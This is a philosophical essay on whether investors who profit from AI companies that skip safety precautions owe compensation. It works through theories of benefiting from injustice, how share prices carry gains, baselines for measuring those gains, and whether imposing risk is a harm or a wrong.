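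Someone can intend what will happen anyway, since people often make plans around things they can't prevent. Suppose a landowner is about to breach a dam illegally. The flood will wreck the houses in the valley and leave rich silt on the fields of a few farmers, who can't stop it. Some of the farmers foresee the silt and are appalled, while others are secretly pleased. One borrows money, buys extra seed, and plans to keep the profits from an enormous crop. They all get the same silt, but only the farmer who bought the seed has acted on an intention to profit from the flood.

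But a farmer who wanted to give the crop to the flooded families would have to buy the same seed, so buying it can't be all that is wrong. The plan to keep the proceeds seems objectionable, but anyone who thinks that farmers may keep such a windfall will see nothing wrong with planning to. If the families should have the money, the intention may make a farmer more blameworthy for keeping it. It is less clear that the intention could create the debt by itself.

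Goodin and Barry had argued earlier that the father's guilty intentions in the Harvard case don't become the child's. This is compatible with the later paper, which concerns what beneficiaries themselves intend.

*Intention, benefits, and benefitting from injustice* (Jin, 2015) also complains that earlier theories don't analyse the beneficiary's moral psychology. Jin sorts all cases of benefiting from injustice into three categories and argues that we can in principle determine how responsible the beneficiaries in each category are. But Jin presents the theory more as an account of how the beneficiary's psychology matters than as a perfect solution.

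### Profiting from what you oppose

If choosing to gain from a wrong is always wrong, some admirable people are acting wrongly. Unterreiner begins with a scene from the 2005 film *Thank You for Smoking*. Nick Naylor, a spokesman for the tobacco industry, appears on television with Ron Goode, who works for an anti-smoking organisation, and a 15-year-old boy who has cancer. Naylor tells the audience that people like Goode want boys like this one to die, because the deaths bring in money. The accusation is unfair, but Goode's salary does depend on the harm he is fighting.

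The people who gain most from an injustice are sometimes the ones who oppose it most, which Unterreiner calls the paradox of the benefiting Samaritan. Newspapers that criticise an unjust president may gain readers and advertising they would not have had under a better one. In another example, a director is about to release a patriotic film about soldiers hunting terrorists when a real attack kills many people. The angry public flocks to the film, and the director gets rich.

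All of them could have avoided the gain. Goode could have worked for an insurance company, and the director could have given the tickets away. Under Pasternak's duty, they therefore seem to be wrongdoers and might even have to pay more than they gained, which Unterreiner finds hard to believe. He concludes that people who benefit voluntarily are wrongdoers only if they also intend to use the injustice mainly as a means to their own benefit.

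This proposal relies on the doctrine of double effect, which holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect that they may not cause on purpose. It may be permissible for a pilot to bomb an important enough arms depot knowing that 100 civilians nearby will die, but it is not permissible to kill 100 civilians to terrify the rest. The newspapers' profits are likewise a side effect of their criticism, whereas someone who sells tickets to an unjust execution makes money from the injustice itself.

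Unterreiner tests whether intention alone makes a difference by imagining that a reporter finds Goode's diary. In it, Goode cheers each rise in teenage deaths because it means a raise and a holiday in Cancún, and hopes the tobacco company Philip Morris doesn't go bankrupt, since frightened people donate. Unterreiner thinks this Goode owes something and the sincere Goode doesn't. He leaves the amount open, so it could be one cent or Goode's entire salary.

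The diary makes us think less of Goode, but he did the same work for the same pay, and smokers got the same help from him. Someone could find him contemptible, as Murphy found the man by the swimming pool, without thinking that cancer patients have a claim to his salary.

Another of Unterreiner's arguments relies on a pair of cases from the philosopher Victor Tadros. In both, an attacker is about to do 12 units of damage to a victim, and a bystander can prevent this only by doing 7 units of damage to the victim first. In the first case, the bystander acts to protect the victim and owes nothing. In the second, the bystander hates the victim and simply wants to be the one who does the damage. Unterreiner thinks that this bystander does owe compensation, even though the victim is again 5 units better off.

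This suggests that intentions can affect what people owe for harm they inflict, but it doesn't show that the same is true of people who only gain. An example in Unterreiner's earlier version of *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan* has the same weakness. A manager fires an incompetent employee and wins a promotion for handling staff well. He owes her nothing if he fired her for incompetence, but he owes her compensation if he fired her because she is a woman. He owes it because he discriminated against her, so the example tells us little about a colleague who merely got her office.

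A case about a mob boss comes closer to what investors do. The boss leaves the profits of his crimes in trust for his granddaughter, but his lawyer embezzles them to buy himself luxuries. Parr thinks a gain is tainted only if the wrongdoer meant the recipient to have it, so the money would be tainted in the granddaughter's hands but not in the lawyer's. Unterreiner thinks the reverse, because she would have received the money passively, while the lawyer schemed to get it. To remove the theft from the case, Unterreiner then makes the boss's fortune the prize in a lottery. The lawyer passionately hopes to win and buys as many tickets as the rules allow. Unterreiner believes it would still be wrong for him to spend the winnings on himself.

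Like that lawyer, a person who knowingly buys shares in a reckless company on the secondary market pays for the chance to profit and breaks no rules. But most of the company's earnings, unlike the lottery prize, may have nothing to do with any wrong.

### Buying shares in order to give

Suppose Clara thinks AI companies are developing the technology recklessly, but expects their shares to rise. She buys $100,000 worth from other investors, sells them once they have doubled in value, and gives the $100,000 profit to AI safety researchers. None of the philosophers discusses an investor like Clara, but Unterreiner's proposal is the most directly relevant to her.

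There is a strong case for what Clara did. The companies received none of her money, and if she hadn't bought the shares, somebody else would have owned them and might have spent the profit on themselves. Unterreiner argues that it is wrong to use such gains for personal enrichment, but not wrong in itself to acquire them. Leaving aside the theft, even the lawyer would have done nothing wrong by seeking the mob boss's money if he had given it to an anti-corruption charity or to a good enough unrelated cause. By that standard, Clara has done nothing wrong either.

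Clara's case is harder to defend under the doctrine of double effect. Unterreiner uses Joseph Mangan's version, which has four conditions, one of which is that the good effect must not come about by means of the bad one. The newspapers meet this condition because they could criticise the president without profiting from it. Clara can't make her donation without the profit. If profiting from a wrong is the bad effect, she intends it as her means of doing good. She therefore passes one part of Unterreiner's proposal but seems to fail another. In the earlier version, Unterreiner puts her somewhere in between, since he says that using people for the greater good is bad but using them for our own good is worse.

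If Clara would be just as happy for the companies to make their money safely, she is not using the people in danger as a means, any more than the pilot is using the civilians near the depot. An investor who picks a company because it skips tests, and expects it to beat rivals that run them, is relying on the wrongdoing, even if all the profit goes to charity. Clara's own opinions complicate her case, because if she thinks nobody could build these systems at the current speed without being reckless, she can hardly say she was betting on a safe version of the same business.

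Still, it seems more important that Clara didn't enrich herself. The usual complaint against voluntary beneficiaries is that they wanted to gain personally from other people's suffering, and she kept nothing. Unterreiner also thinks it is probably permissible to benefit from an injustice if what you do to relieve it is worth more than what you gain. Clara might meet that condition if the research is good, though a donation can easily be worth less to the people in danger than it cost her.

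Giving the money to researchers may not settle what Clara owes to victims. Suppose one of the companies has injured people and can't compensate them. On Butt's view, Clara owes them whatever part of her profit came from the wrong that injured them, and she can't pay that debt with a gift to a laboratory. Unterreiner says his principle supplements the duty to compensate. But he is also persuaded by Parr, who thinks it unfair to favour the victims of one injustice just because somebody happened to profit from it. Unterreiner thinks it would be strange to forbid a beneficiary from using the gains to help victims of another, unprofitable injustice if they are close to starving and the victims of the profitable one still have a fairly good life. He doesn't say how to combine this view with the duty to compensate. Someone who believes in directed duties would answer that Clara can help the starving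 with her own money.

It can also be hard to tell whether someone has really given the money away. Unterreiner asks what we should say if the lawyer gave the trust fund to a charity that teaches music at his own children's school, or used it to start a business that paid its workers well. Clara might similarly fund an institute that employs her husband, or put the money into a start-up that sells safety tools and keep a stake in the company. The safety work could be excellent in both cases, but she would be getting some of the benefit back.

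Until she gives the money away, Clara holds the same gain as any other shareholder. She might change her mind when the shares have doubled, or decide to wait until they double again. In the meantime, she has a reason to want the companies to do well. If the government proposed a law that would delay new models, she might support it because she thinks it would make people safer, but also notice that it would cost her favourite researchers $30,000. In the diary, Goode hoped that Philip Morris would survive, and Clara could end up hoping for something similar with much better motives. A legally binding promise to give would deal with the risk that she keeps the money or delays the gift, but not with her interest in the companies' success.

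### Four people who hold shares

Investors' choices and knowledge vary widely and may change while they own the shares. The table compares four shareholders in the company that skipped its precautions.

| Holder | Did they choose the gain? | Did they know about the wrong? | Could they have avoided the gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pension saver | No | Usually not | Only if the scheme offers another fund |
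| Employee paid in shares | Partly, by taking the job | Depends on the work they do | Sometimes, by asking for cash or leaving |
| Knowing later buyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Founding investor | Yes | Often not when investing, since it hadn't happened yet | Yes, by not investing |

The pension saver starts as an innocent beneficiary. If she reads about the skipped precautions and could move her savings by filling in a form, any further gains begin to look voluntary, although the earlier ones don't. If her scheme offers only one fund, she still can't avoid the gain, and her plans would matter on Goodin and Pasternak's argument. If she decides to retire two years early because she expects the company to go on skipping tests and making money, she would be a little like the farmer with the seed. It would be harsh to say the same of someone who simply looks at the total on her annual statement and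 books a holiday.

Employees are harder to judge because they work for their shares, and some of what they receive is ordinary pay they could have earned elsewhere. A payroll clerk who learns about the skipped tests may have a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, and could lose far more by resigning than the shares are worth. That is closer to duress than anything an outside investor faces. A safety researcher at the same company is in Goode's position, since the job exists because of the danger. If the researcher took it to make the models safer, Unterreiner would probably let them keep the shares. But if they stay quiet about a dangerous model to protect the share price until they can sell, they no longer count as any kind of Samaritan.

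Pasternak's argument applies most clearly to a later buyer who knows about the wrongdoing, since this buyer chose the gain, had plenty of other investments available and gave the company no money. For Pasternak this is enough to make the purchase wrong, while Unterreiner would also consider the buyer's intention. A buyer who regrets the purchase can't undo the gain just by selling, because selling ends future gains from the shares but turns the existing gain into cash and passes the shares to somebody else.

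The founding investor gave the company money that it may have spent on the rushed work. An investor who knew, or should have known, what the money would pay for helped to bring about the wrong, which is a reason to hold them responsible even if they never profited. Such an investor might answer that they backed this company to stop a more reckless one from getting there first, much as Tadros's bystander does 7 units of damage to prevent 12. That would be a good defence if it were true. But unlike the bystander's act, which prevents the attacker's, a new AI company may just give the reckless one another competitor to race against.

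The other holders can also contribute to the wrongdoing, rather than only benefit from it. An employee might approve a release that should have waited, and a later buyer might vote for directors who promise to cut testing. Someone who knowingly buys new shares from such a company also contributes, because the money goes to the company. Even ordinary trading may help a company slightly, because a high share price makes it cheaper to raise money, but one small purchase has almost no effect on the price.

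We don't need the argument from benefit to hold someone responsible once they have knowingly contributed to a wrong, and sometimes that argument wouldn't work anyway. Suppose the founding investor put in $10 million, urged the managers to skip the tests, and lost everything when the company collapsed after injuring thousands of people. This investor has no gain to give up and so owes nothing under the beneficiary pays principle. The injured people can still say that the investor helped to cause what happened to them.

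## Whether a shareholder's return comes from the wrong

The baker's extra money came from customers who had stopped going to the café. A shareholder's money usually comes from another investor, who pays more for the shares than the shareholder did. Sandbu (2012) argued in *Stakeholder Duties* that such gains are too loosely connected with a company's conduct to make investors responsible for it. Sandbu considered investors who know what the company is doing, so the argument doesn't depend on their ignorance.

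### Investing in a burglar

Sandbu imagines a burglar who has just left prison and needs money for lock picks, a crowbar and quiet shoes. You can lend the money and get it back with interest in three months, which is like buying a bond. Or you can provide it in return for everything stolen, minus a reasonable salary for the burglar, which is more like buying shares. Most people would think you share some responsibility for the burglaries either way, and an obvious explanation is that you stand to profit from them. Taking a share of the loot might seem worse than lending, because you make more money the more the burglar steals.

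Suppose the burglar instead issues pieces of paper that promise the holder a small part of the loot. Hundreds of people buy them, and you buy one from another investor for a cent. A recent police crackdown on burglary has lowered the price, and you expect it to end soon. You plan to sell the paper when the price recovers and don't care whether the burglar ever pays you anything. Sandbu says you are no longer necessarily benefiting from burglary, and compares you with someone who invests in a company that makes burglar alarms.

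Most shareholders in large companies are more like the buyer of this paper than the burglar's original backer. They buy their shares from other investors and expect to sell them to others, so they gain or lose mainly through changes in the price, especially when the company has no profits to distribute. Anthropic lost $42 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), so anyone who has made money from its shares has made it through the price.

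Sandbu accepts that share prices depend partly on what people expect a company to earn, and therefore on how it behaves, but thinks the connection is too indirect. Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, can produce almost the same gains without any tie to the company. An option to buy shares at a fixed price becomes more valuable when the shares rise, even though the company is not a party to the contract. Someone who insures against a company defaulting on its debts gains or loses with the company much as a lender does. Sandbu finds it absurd to hold the insurer as responsible as the lender for the company's actions, and instead bases shareholders' responsibility on complicity, arguing that the company acts on their behalf.

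### Other people who profit

The examples of the insurer and the alarm maker show that people can profit from a company's wrongdoing without investing in the company. The shareholders can still profit too, and a defender of the beneficiary pays principle could agree that they all gain. It would be absurd to blame the insurer for what the company did, but the principle doesn't blame anyone for gaining.

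The philosopher Christopher Kutz raised a similar objection to an earlier version of Sandbu's paper. With harms such as climate change, Kutz said, companies rarely intend to do wrong, and we need to know only whether investors have a special role in paying for a change of course. Showing this should take much less proof than blaming them. Sandbu replied that companies do commit outright wrongs, and that investors still have to decide what they themselves ought to do. Both points are fair, but someone who made money from a company's wrong might have to help pay for it even if they were not to blame.

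Gains from shares also differ from gains from derivatives. Suppose two traders who own no shares in the AI company bet on its share price. When the skipped precautions push the price up, one trader wins $1 million and the other loses $1 million. Together they have gained nothing, and the winner's money came from somebody who agreed to the bet. The shareholders as a group are richer, because the company they own is worth more. That is a reason to hold the shareholders responsible first, even if the winning trader also gained.

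Sandbu expects defenders of the benefits argument to point out that shareholders have legal rights against the company and traders don't. Sandbu replies that the rights would then create the responsibility, and it's unclear what the gain adds. But the rights could explain how shareholders received the value of the skipped precautions, while the gain explains why they might have to give some of it up. Under the principle, a shareholder who had the same rights but hadn't gained would owe nothing.

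The alarm maker makes money by protecting people from burglary, much as Unterreiner's newspapers make money by criticising an unjust president. An oil exporter in a case from Haydar and Øverland is harder to excuse. One country unjustly invades another and destroys its oil facilities. This raises the price of oil, so an uninvolved third country earns more from its own. Haydar and Øverland think the third country has no special duty to the victim. Duus-Otterström disagrees, because the third country now has revenue that the invaded country would have earned, and its market share grew automatically as the other's shrank.

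If Duus-Otterström is right, a gain can come from a wrong even when it arrives through a market price. But this reasoning doesn't directly connect the fund's gain to the people the company put in danger. If the company had taken more care, its rivals might have kept some of their customers, and some of the $30 million would then have gone to the rivals' shareholders, but none to the people in danger.

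Sandbu's complaint that the connection is roundabout also raises a more general problem, which Unterreiner illustrates with two cases. In the first, an armed robbery delays Jenny's subway train, and she uses the spare fifteen minutes to buy a lottery ticket that wins a million dollars. She wouldn't have won without the robbery, but it seems a stretch to call her prize a benefit from it. In the second, the fleeing robber drops the loot in an abandoned lot. Over the next three weeks Robert, who lives nearby, loses his job, starts an art degree and moves to another apartment, and he finds the loot on his new route. Many things had to happen before Robert found the money, but he has still benefited from the robbery.

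A gain can therefore come from a wrong through a long series of events. When investors expect a company to attract more customers by skipping precautions, they pay more for its shares because they expect some of the proceeds. A shareholder's gain from that higher price is closer to finding the loot than to winning the lottery. Similarly, the price of the burglar's paper recovers because investors expect the burglar to steal more once the police lose interest. Even a holder who doesn't care about the loot can sell at a profit because other investors want a share of it.

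Prices also change for reasons that have nothing to do with a company's conduct. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the shares, which Anthropic had sold at $83, began trading at $111.50 and reached $114.99. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that they closed at just over $97. Someone who bought in the offering and sold as soon as trading opened made $28.50 a share, while whoever bought from them was down about $14 a share by the end of the day. Neither the gain nor the loss requires a change in Anthropic's conduct that day. Sandbu is right that a shareholder's profit need not come from what the company did, but some of it may, and how much depends partly on the price the shareholder paid.

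### Who ends up with the $30 million

Suppose the fund sells its stake to a university for its full value of $100 million, $30 million of which reflects the skipped precautions. The fund now has that $30 million in cash. The university has gained nothing, because its shares are worth what it paid for them.

A newspaper then reveals that the company skipped the precautions. Regulators force the company to take them, and the stake falls to $70 million. The university now owns the shares, but it has lost $30 million. If we asked the current shareholders to give up the gains from the company's wrong, we would be asking the university for money it had already paid to the fund.

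This objection is stronger than Sandbu's because it shows that some shareholders haven't benefited. But it also shows that the gain doesn't disappear when shares change hands, since the fund received that gain when it sold its shares.

The same reasoning applies to the fund's own purchase. If it bought its stake from an earlier shareholder for $10 million, it gained the full $30 million only if the skipped precautions had not already raised that price. If they had, the earlier shareholder received part of the gain. A later buyer who knows about the wrong may therefore have behaved worse than the founding investor but gained much less from the wrong.

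The university can still gain from the wrong if it pays less than $100 million. Suppose investors already know about the skipped precautions and think there is a 50% chance that regulators will act. If the regulators act, the stake will be worth $70 million, and if they don't, it will be worth $100 million. Ignoring any extra discount for risk, investors would pay the average:

0.5 × $70 million + 0.5 × $100 million = $85 million

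The fund sells at that price and receives $15 million more than it would have got for a stake in a careful company. If the regulators do nothing, the university makes $15 million, so it and the fund split the $30 million equally. If the regulators act, the university loses $15 million. The university, like the buyer of the burglar's paper, bought a chance to profit from a wrong going unpunished.

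Even a large profit after the purchase need not come from the wrong. Suppose the university pays the full $100 million and the company's value then grows by half, as it would have if the company had been careful. The university makes $50 million. It would have made the same amount by investing $100 million in a careful version of the company, because the shares would have been cheaper and it could have bought more of them. But if the company skips another set of tests that investors had expected it to run, the university gains from any resulting rise in the price, because it now owns the shares.

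If the university had bought $100 million of new shares directly from the company at the same inflated price, the $30 million would have gone to the company. Earlier shareholders would have benefited too, since the company would have raised more money without selling a larger stake.

The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, faces a related problem when it decides whether to fine a company, because the current shareholders bear the cost. Its statement on such penalties (SEC 2006) describes the case for a fine as strongest when shareholders have received an improper benefit from the violation, and weakest when the current shareholders are its main victims. The statement quotes a 1990 Senate report that allows courts to consider how much the company's shareholders have changed since the violation. In the example, a $30 million fine would reduce the value of the university's shares and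 cost the fund nothing.

### When shares are hard to sell

Sandbu's argument relies on investors being able to sell easily, and OpenAI is still private. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, reported that when the company filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June, it said some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company." Sandbu accepts that the benefits argument works more easily when an investor deals directly with a business, as the burglar's first backer did. A venture capital fund that negotiates a stake with a private AI company looks much like that backer, and its money goes to the company.

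But investors in private companies often expect to profit by selling too. An early investor in OpenAI who sells on the market after it lists will profit from a change in price, just like someone who buys and sells listed shares. If gains from price changes never come from a company's conduct, this investor's gain doesn't either, even though they may have dealt directly with the company for years.

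It would also be strange if a listing changed where an existing gain came from. Suppose an early investor has made $30 million because a private company skipped precautions, and the next morning the company lists at the same valuation. The investor can now sell to anybody, which makes it easier to turn the gain into money, but the shares are valuable for the same reasons as the day before.

Even then, some shareholders may have to wait to sell. Anthropic's staff could sell only 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*. An employee with shares worth $1 million could have sold $100,000 worth that day. If the company had done wrong and the facts came out before the employee could sell the other $900,000 worth, they might lose much of what the wrong had added. In a private company, nearly every shareholder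 may be in that position, so fewer will have turned the gain into cash by selling to someone else. Their gains are also harder to measure, because the latest share price may be months old.

### What the gain is compared with

The $30 million comes from comparing the fund's $100 million stake with one in a careful version of the same company. But the careful company might have lost to its rivals and left the fund with only $5 million, which would make the gain $95 million. Or the fund might have put its original $10 million in an index fund and now have $20 million, which would make the gain $80 million.

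| What the fund might have had instead | Value | Gain from the actual stake |
|---|---|---|
| A stake in the same company if it had been careful and done well | $70 million | $30 million |
| An index fund | $20 million | $80 million |
| A stake in the same company if it had been careful and lost to its rivals | $5 million | $95 million |

The $30 million and $95 million figures both compare the fund with an investor in a careful company. They differ mostly because they rest on different predictions about how well that company's business would have done. A comparison with an index fund, by contrast, assumes a different investment.

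The wrong was skipping the precautions, so Butt's limit on what beneficiaries owe depends on how the fund would have done if the company had been careful. If the fund would have ended up with $5 million, it could have to give up as much as $95 million, which is more than its $90 million profit. It would then keep only half the money it invested, but it would have lost the other half anyway if the company had taken the precautions.

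The baseline also depends on why the company would have lost if it had been careful. If its rivals would have built better models with proper care, $5 million is a sensible baseline. If they would have won only by skipping tests, we have to decide whether to imagine just this company behaving properly or all of them. Butt compares the actual world with one in which people treat one another justly, so the rivals would have been careful too, and the fund's stake might have kept most of its value. Duus-Otterström asks where resources would have been without a particular unjust act. If we remove only this company's wrong, its reckless rivals take its customers and the stake falls to $5 million. On that comparison, the more reckless the rivals were, the more the fund gained from its own company's recklessness.

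An index fund could be the right comparison for two reasons. The first is that the fund might never have bought the stake if the company had been careful, because the stake would have looked like a poor investment. We would then compare the fund's return with what its managers' next-best choice would have earned, just as Sam's gain from Polly's bribe was the difference between his salary and what his next-best job would have paid. If that choice was an index fund, the fund gained $80 million.

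The other reason is that investing in the company may itself have been wrong. On Pasternak's view, a fund that knew about the skipped precautions should have invested elsewhere. We would then compare its gain with what an acceptable investment would have earned. This comparison wouldn't apply to an innocent fund, which had no reason to avoid the company.

The right comparison also depends on what the company did wrong. Duus-Otterström points out that in the climate debate, the benefits of excessive emissions, of governments' failure to prevent climate change and of the changing climate itself may go to different people. Similarly, if an AI company wronged people only by skipping tests, we can compare it with the same company running them. If it was wrong to build such systems at all with current knowledge, there is no careful version of the company to compare it with, and an index fund is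 a better comparison.

Even an index fund may not be a clean alternative, because it may hold AI companies too. Suppose $1 million of the index fund's $10 million profit came from the same skipped precautions. Without that $1 million, the alternative would have been worth $19 million and the fund's gain would be $81 million. The correction is small here, but it would be much larger for an index made up mostly of AI companies and their suppliers.

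All these comparisons subtract what the fund would have had from what it has. The result can be strange when one wrong replaces another. Suppose the managers would have stolen a rival's code if they hadn't skipped the tests, and the stake would have reached $100 million either way. By this simple comparison, the fund gained nothing from the skipped tests. Kamm (2003) discusses a similar problem in the law of injuries, where someone hurts you but you would have suffered the same injury anyway. Kamm asks whether to measure the harm from your earlier, uninjured condition or from how you would otherwise have ended up.

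If we measure from the $10 million that the fund started with, its gain is $90 million. This avoids the strange answer but includes the $60 million that the fund would have made from a careful company. We could instead say that someone benefits from a wrong if it produced something good that they now have, even if they would have had it anyway. Duus-Otterström finds this idea in Lippert-Rasmussen's *Affirmative Action, Historical Injustice, and the Concept of Beneficiaries* (2016), which also distinguishes several ways of setting a baseline. Under this definition, the fund would be a beneficiary even if the managers would otherwise have stolen the code, but we still wouldn't know how much of the $100 million the skipped tests produced.

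For an innocent fund, the best comparison seems to be with a company that neither skipped the tests nor stole the code. This removes the wrong without counting ordinary investment profits as gains from it. The fund's managers must still estimate how a careful company would have done, and they have an obvious reason to estimate $70 million rather than $5 million.

The SEC has had a similar argument about gains that are hard to measure. Mondaq's *Commissioner Crenshaw Urges Reconsideration of SEC Policy on Penalties* describes a speech in which Crenshaw criticised the 2006 statement and argued that a company should not get a lighter penalty just because nobody can calculate its whole benefit "with exact precision." Her argument is persuasive when the company did wrong and is responsible for the uncertainty, but an innocent fund isn't responsible for the uncertainty and so has a better claim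 to the benefit of the doubt.

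## Whether gains from risk are owed before any harm occurs

Suppose the company released its model a year ago without the tests it was obliged to run, and nobody has been harmed. The model might still hurt someone, or the danger may have passed. The fund's managers agree that $30 million of the fund's gain came from the skipped precautions. Does the fund have to give up any of that money?

Philosophers developed these theories mostly for wrongs that had already harmed someone. Butt counts people as victims only if they have been harmed. Those whom the company endangered but didn't hurt are as well off as they would have been if it had run the tests, so there is no loss for the fund to help compensate.

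Goodin and Barry don't require that anyone has suffered a loss. They would make the ten students pay even if the bribes had kept nobody else out of Harvard. But bribing an official is wrong regardless of the consequences, whereas skipping a safety test seems wrong mainly because it might lead to harm. If a company does no wrong when it endangers people and no harm follows, a fund that invested in it has no wrongful gain to give up.

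Butt's principle therefore applies to the fund only if being at risk is itself a harm, whereas Goodin and Barry's view applies if exposing others to a risk of harm is a wrong.

### Is being at risk a harm?

Philosophers often discuss this using a case of Russian roulette. In the version in *A unificationist approach to wrongful pure risking* (Maheshwari 2024), Bill finds Joe asleep, puts a gun to Joe's head for fun and pulls the trigger. The gun has a one in six chance of firing, but it doesn't fire. Most people agree that Bill acted wrongly, but philosophers disagree about why.

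If Joe finds out about the risk, he may be frightened, buy a lock or move house. Bowen (2022), in *'But You Could Have Hurt Me!'*, sets aside these ordinary harms and asks whether the risk alone makes someone worse off.

The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein thinks being at risk can itself harm people, because they want not to be at risk, and it is bad for them when they don't get what they want. Bowen replies that we want to avoid risk only because we want to avoid injury. Suppose Dan hopes for snow only so that he can go skiing. If it snows but he doesn't go, the snow hasn't benefited him. Similarly, the risk didn't harm Joe, because he wanted to be safe only so that nobody would shoot him, and nobody did. Zhou defends a view like Finkelstein's in *Undesirably risky affairs* but concedes that it is widely unpopular.

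Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that risk sets back our interest in autonomy. If someone lays traps in a field, you have fewer places to walk safely, even if you never go there or hear about the traps. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship reviews, objects that this is partly a metaphor, because a wrongdoer can make a bad outcome more likely without removing any of the victim's choices. Bowen adds that playing Russian roulette with a baby would plainly matter, even though the baby has no autonomy to lose.

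The comparison with traps doesn't fit the skipped tests very well, because a trap closes off a particular path. When the chance of an engineered pandemic rises slightly, people can still do everything they could do before, until the pandemic comes. Oberdiek concedes in a note that a trap in a remote forest doesn't reduce the autonomy of someone who lives and works in a city.

Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, appeals to dignity instead. If someone shoots at you and misses, the worst part is that they tried to kill you, and so treated you as a target, rather than that you couldn't safely have stepped to the left. But Placani considers only people who impose a risk in order to do harm. That leaves out Martin, who puts obstacles on a drag-racing course to make the race more exciting and would be devastated if anyone got hurt. A company that skips tests to launch sooner is even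 less like the gunman than Martin is, because it doesn't want the danger. Placani thinks reckless and negligent risks can damage dignity too, but doesn't say which ones do.

Bowen also raises a problem for every theory that counts risk as a harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an electric shock does 100 units of harm, and that one person has a 50% chance of getting it and another a 25% chance. If risk is harmful in proportion to its probability, the first has suffered 50 units and the second 25 before any shock occurs. If both then get the shock, their totals are 150 and 125, although it seems obvious that they have suffered equally. Finkelstein suggests that the shock absorbs the earlier harm, so that both totals are 100. But then the same shock makes the first person worse off by 50 units and the second by 75.

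If Bowen is right, the fund owes nothing under Butt's principle until the company's conduct harms somebody. Fear might be enough, since *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* accepts that imposing a risk can be wrong because of harmful effects such as distress. If a newspaper revealed the skipped tests and people lost sleep or spent money protecting themselves, the fund might owe them something, but it would owe nothing if the company kept its secret. It would be strange for investors' obligations to depend on how well the company hid what it had done.

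### Is it a wrong?

Bowen doesn't excuse the person with the gun. Someone can wrong you without making you worse off. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) reports that many philosophers believe we have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others.

The problem with a right against being put at risk is that nearly everything we do puts somebody at risk. Driving to work endangers other people on the road, and in one of Maheshwari's examples, food offered to a starving person might poison them. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* examines two replies. One is that a risk violates someone's right only if it exceeds some threshold. The other is that rights aren't absolute, so we may sometimes infringe them but then owe compensation.

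Both replies have awkward implications for AI. Suppose the skipped tests gave each of eight billion people an extra one in a billion chance of dying. That is probably below any sensible threshold for one person, but it adds up to eight expected deaths. If the company owes compensation for every infringement, it owes a tiny amount to everyone on earth, and every driver owes something to every pedestrian they pass. Some philosophers accept that people can owe compensation for a risk that harms nobody, a view that *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* attributes to David McCarthy.

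Maheshwari describes several other explanations of what Bill did wrong. Rahul Kumar thinks Bill disappointed Joe's legitimate expectations about how Bill would behave. That explanation would fit a company that had publicly promised to test every model. On another view, which Maheshwari developed with Nyholm, Bill exercised a kind of dominating power over Joe. An AI company that decides alone how much danger everyone else must live with may have such power. But it would have the same power if it ran every test, so domination doesn't explain what is wrong with the extra $30 million.

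A simpler explanation is that it is wrong to risk killing someone because it is wrong to kill them. Tom Parr and Adam Slavny argue that Bill acts wrongly by raising the probability of the facts that would make killing Joe wrong. Maheshwari thinks this is nearly right but fails for some of those facts. For example, killing is sometimes wrong partly because the killer intends it, but Bill is playing for fun, and this doesn't make him any more likely to intend to kill. Maheshwari therefore bases the wrong on the general fact that killing is wrong. On either version, it is usually worse to risk a worse harm.

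This explanation best fits the case of the skipped tests. Releasing a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is wrong because killing people with such a weapon is wrong, and it is much worse than releasing a model that might crash a website. We don't have to show that anyone lost a choice or that the company meant to insult anyone. Good enough reasons can justify a risk, as they do when people drive to work, but we are assuming that this company had none.

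The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd denies that a risk can be a wrong. According to Placani, Hurd argues that to take a risk is to risk a wrong, so it would be circular to say that the wrong consists in taking the risk. Placani answers that the act of risking and the outcome it may lead to are two different wrongs. That seems right, because we can say without circularity that attempted murder is wrong because murder is wrong.

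If Hurd is right, though, a careless company that happens to harm nobody has done no wrong, and even Goodin and Barry's view would give no basis for asking the fund for anything. Bowen reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson sees the appeal of a right against risk but thinks we don't have one. This is a weaker denial than Hurd's, because the company might still have acted wrongly without violating anyone's rights, much as a bribe is wrong even if it keeps nobody out.

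There is a much stronger case that imposing a risk is a wrong than that it is a harm. Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, holds that it may be a wrong but can't be a harm. If it is a wrong but not a harm, Goodin and Barry's argument implies that the fund should give up the $30 million now, while Butt's implies that it can wait.

### When nobody is left to pay

Waiting until harm occurs is reasonable if someone can then pay for the harm. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) illustrates how large it could be with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's entire market value of about $2.2 trillion would cover less than a seventh of the cost of another such pandemic, and that value would fall if the company caused one.

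The harm could also stop the courts from functioning, and nobody could sue over human extinction, as the law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?*. The limit on what a company can pay affects how it behaves beforehand. If a million deaths would bankrupt it, it has no further financial reason to prevent a second million.

Under Butt's principle, only investors who sold before the company collapsed would owe anything, and they may be unable to pay because by then they have spent the money or no longer exist. The venture capital firm a16z says in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that its funds last 10 to 20 years, and offers this as a reason to believe that it wants a healthy AI market in the long run. But a fund that sold its shares in 2027 and closed in 2032 would have nothing left for people whom the model injured in 2035. The money would have gone to the fund's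 backers, who may not know which part of it came from AI.

### Making AI companies pay sooner

Legal scholars have proposed ways to deal with this problem, but they write about the companies that cause the harm rather than the people who gain from it.

Weil begins with the limits of negligence law, which requires an injured person to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Courts usually define reasonable care narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, so that developers would be strictly liable for the harm, however careful they had been. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, would impose strict liability on frontier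 developers for catastrophic harm.

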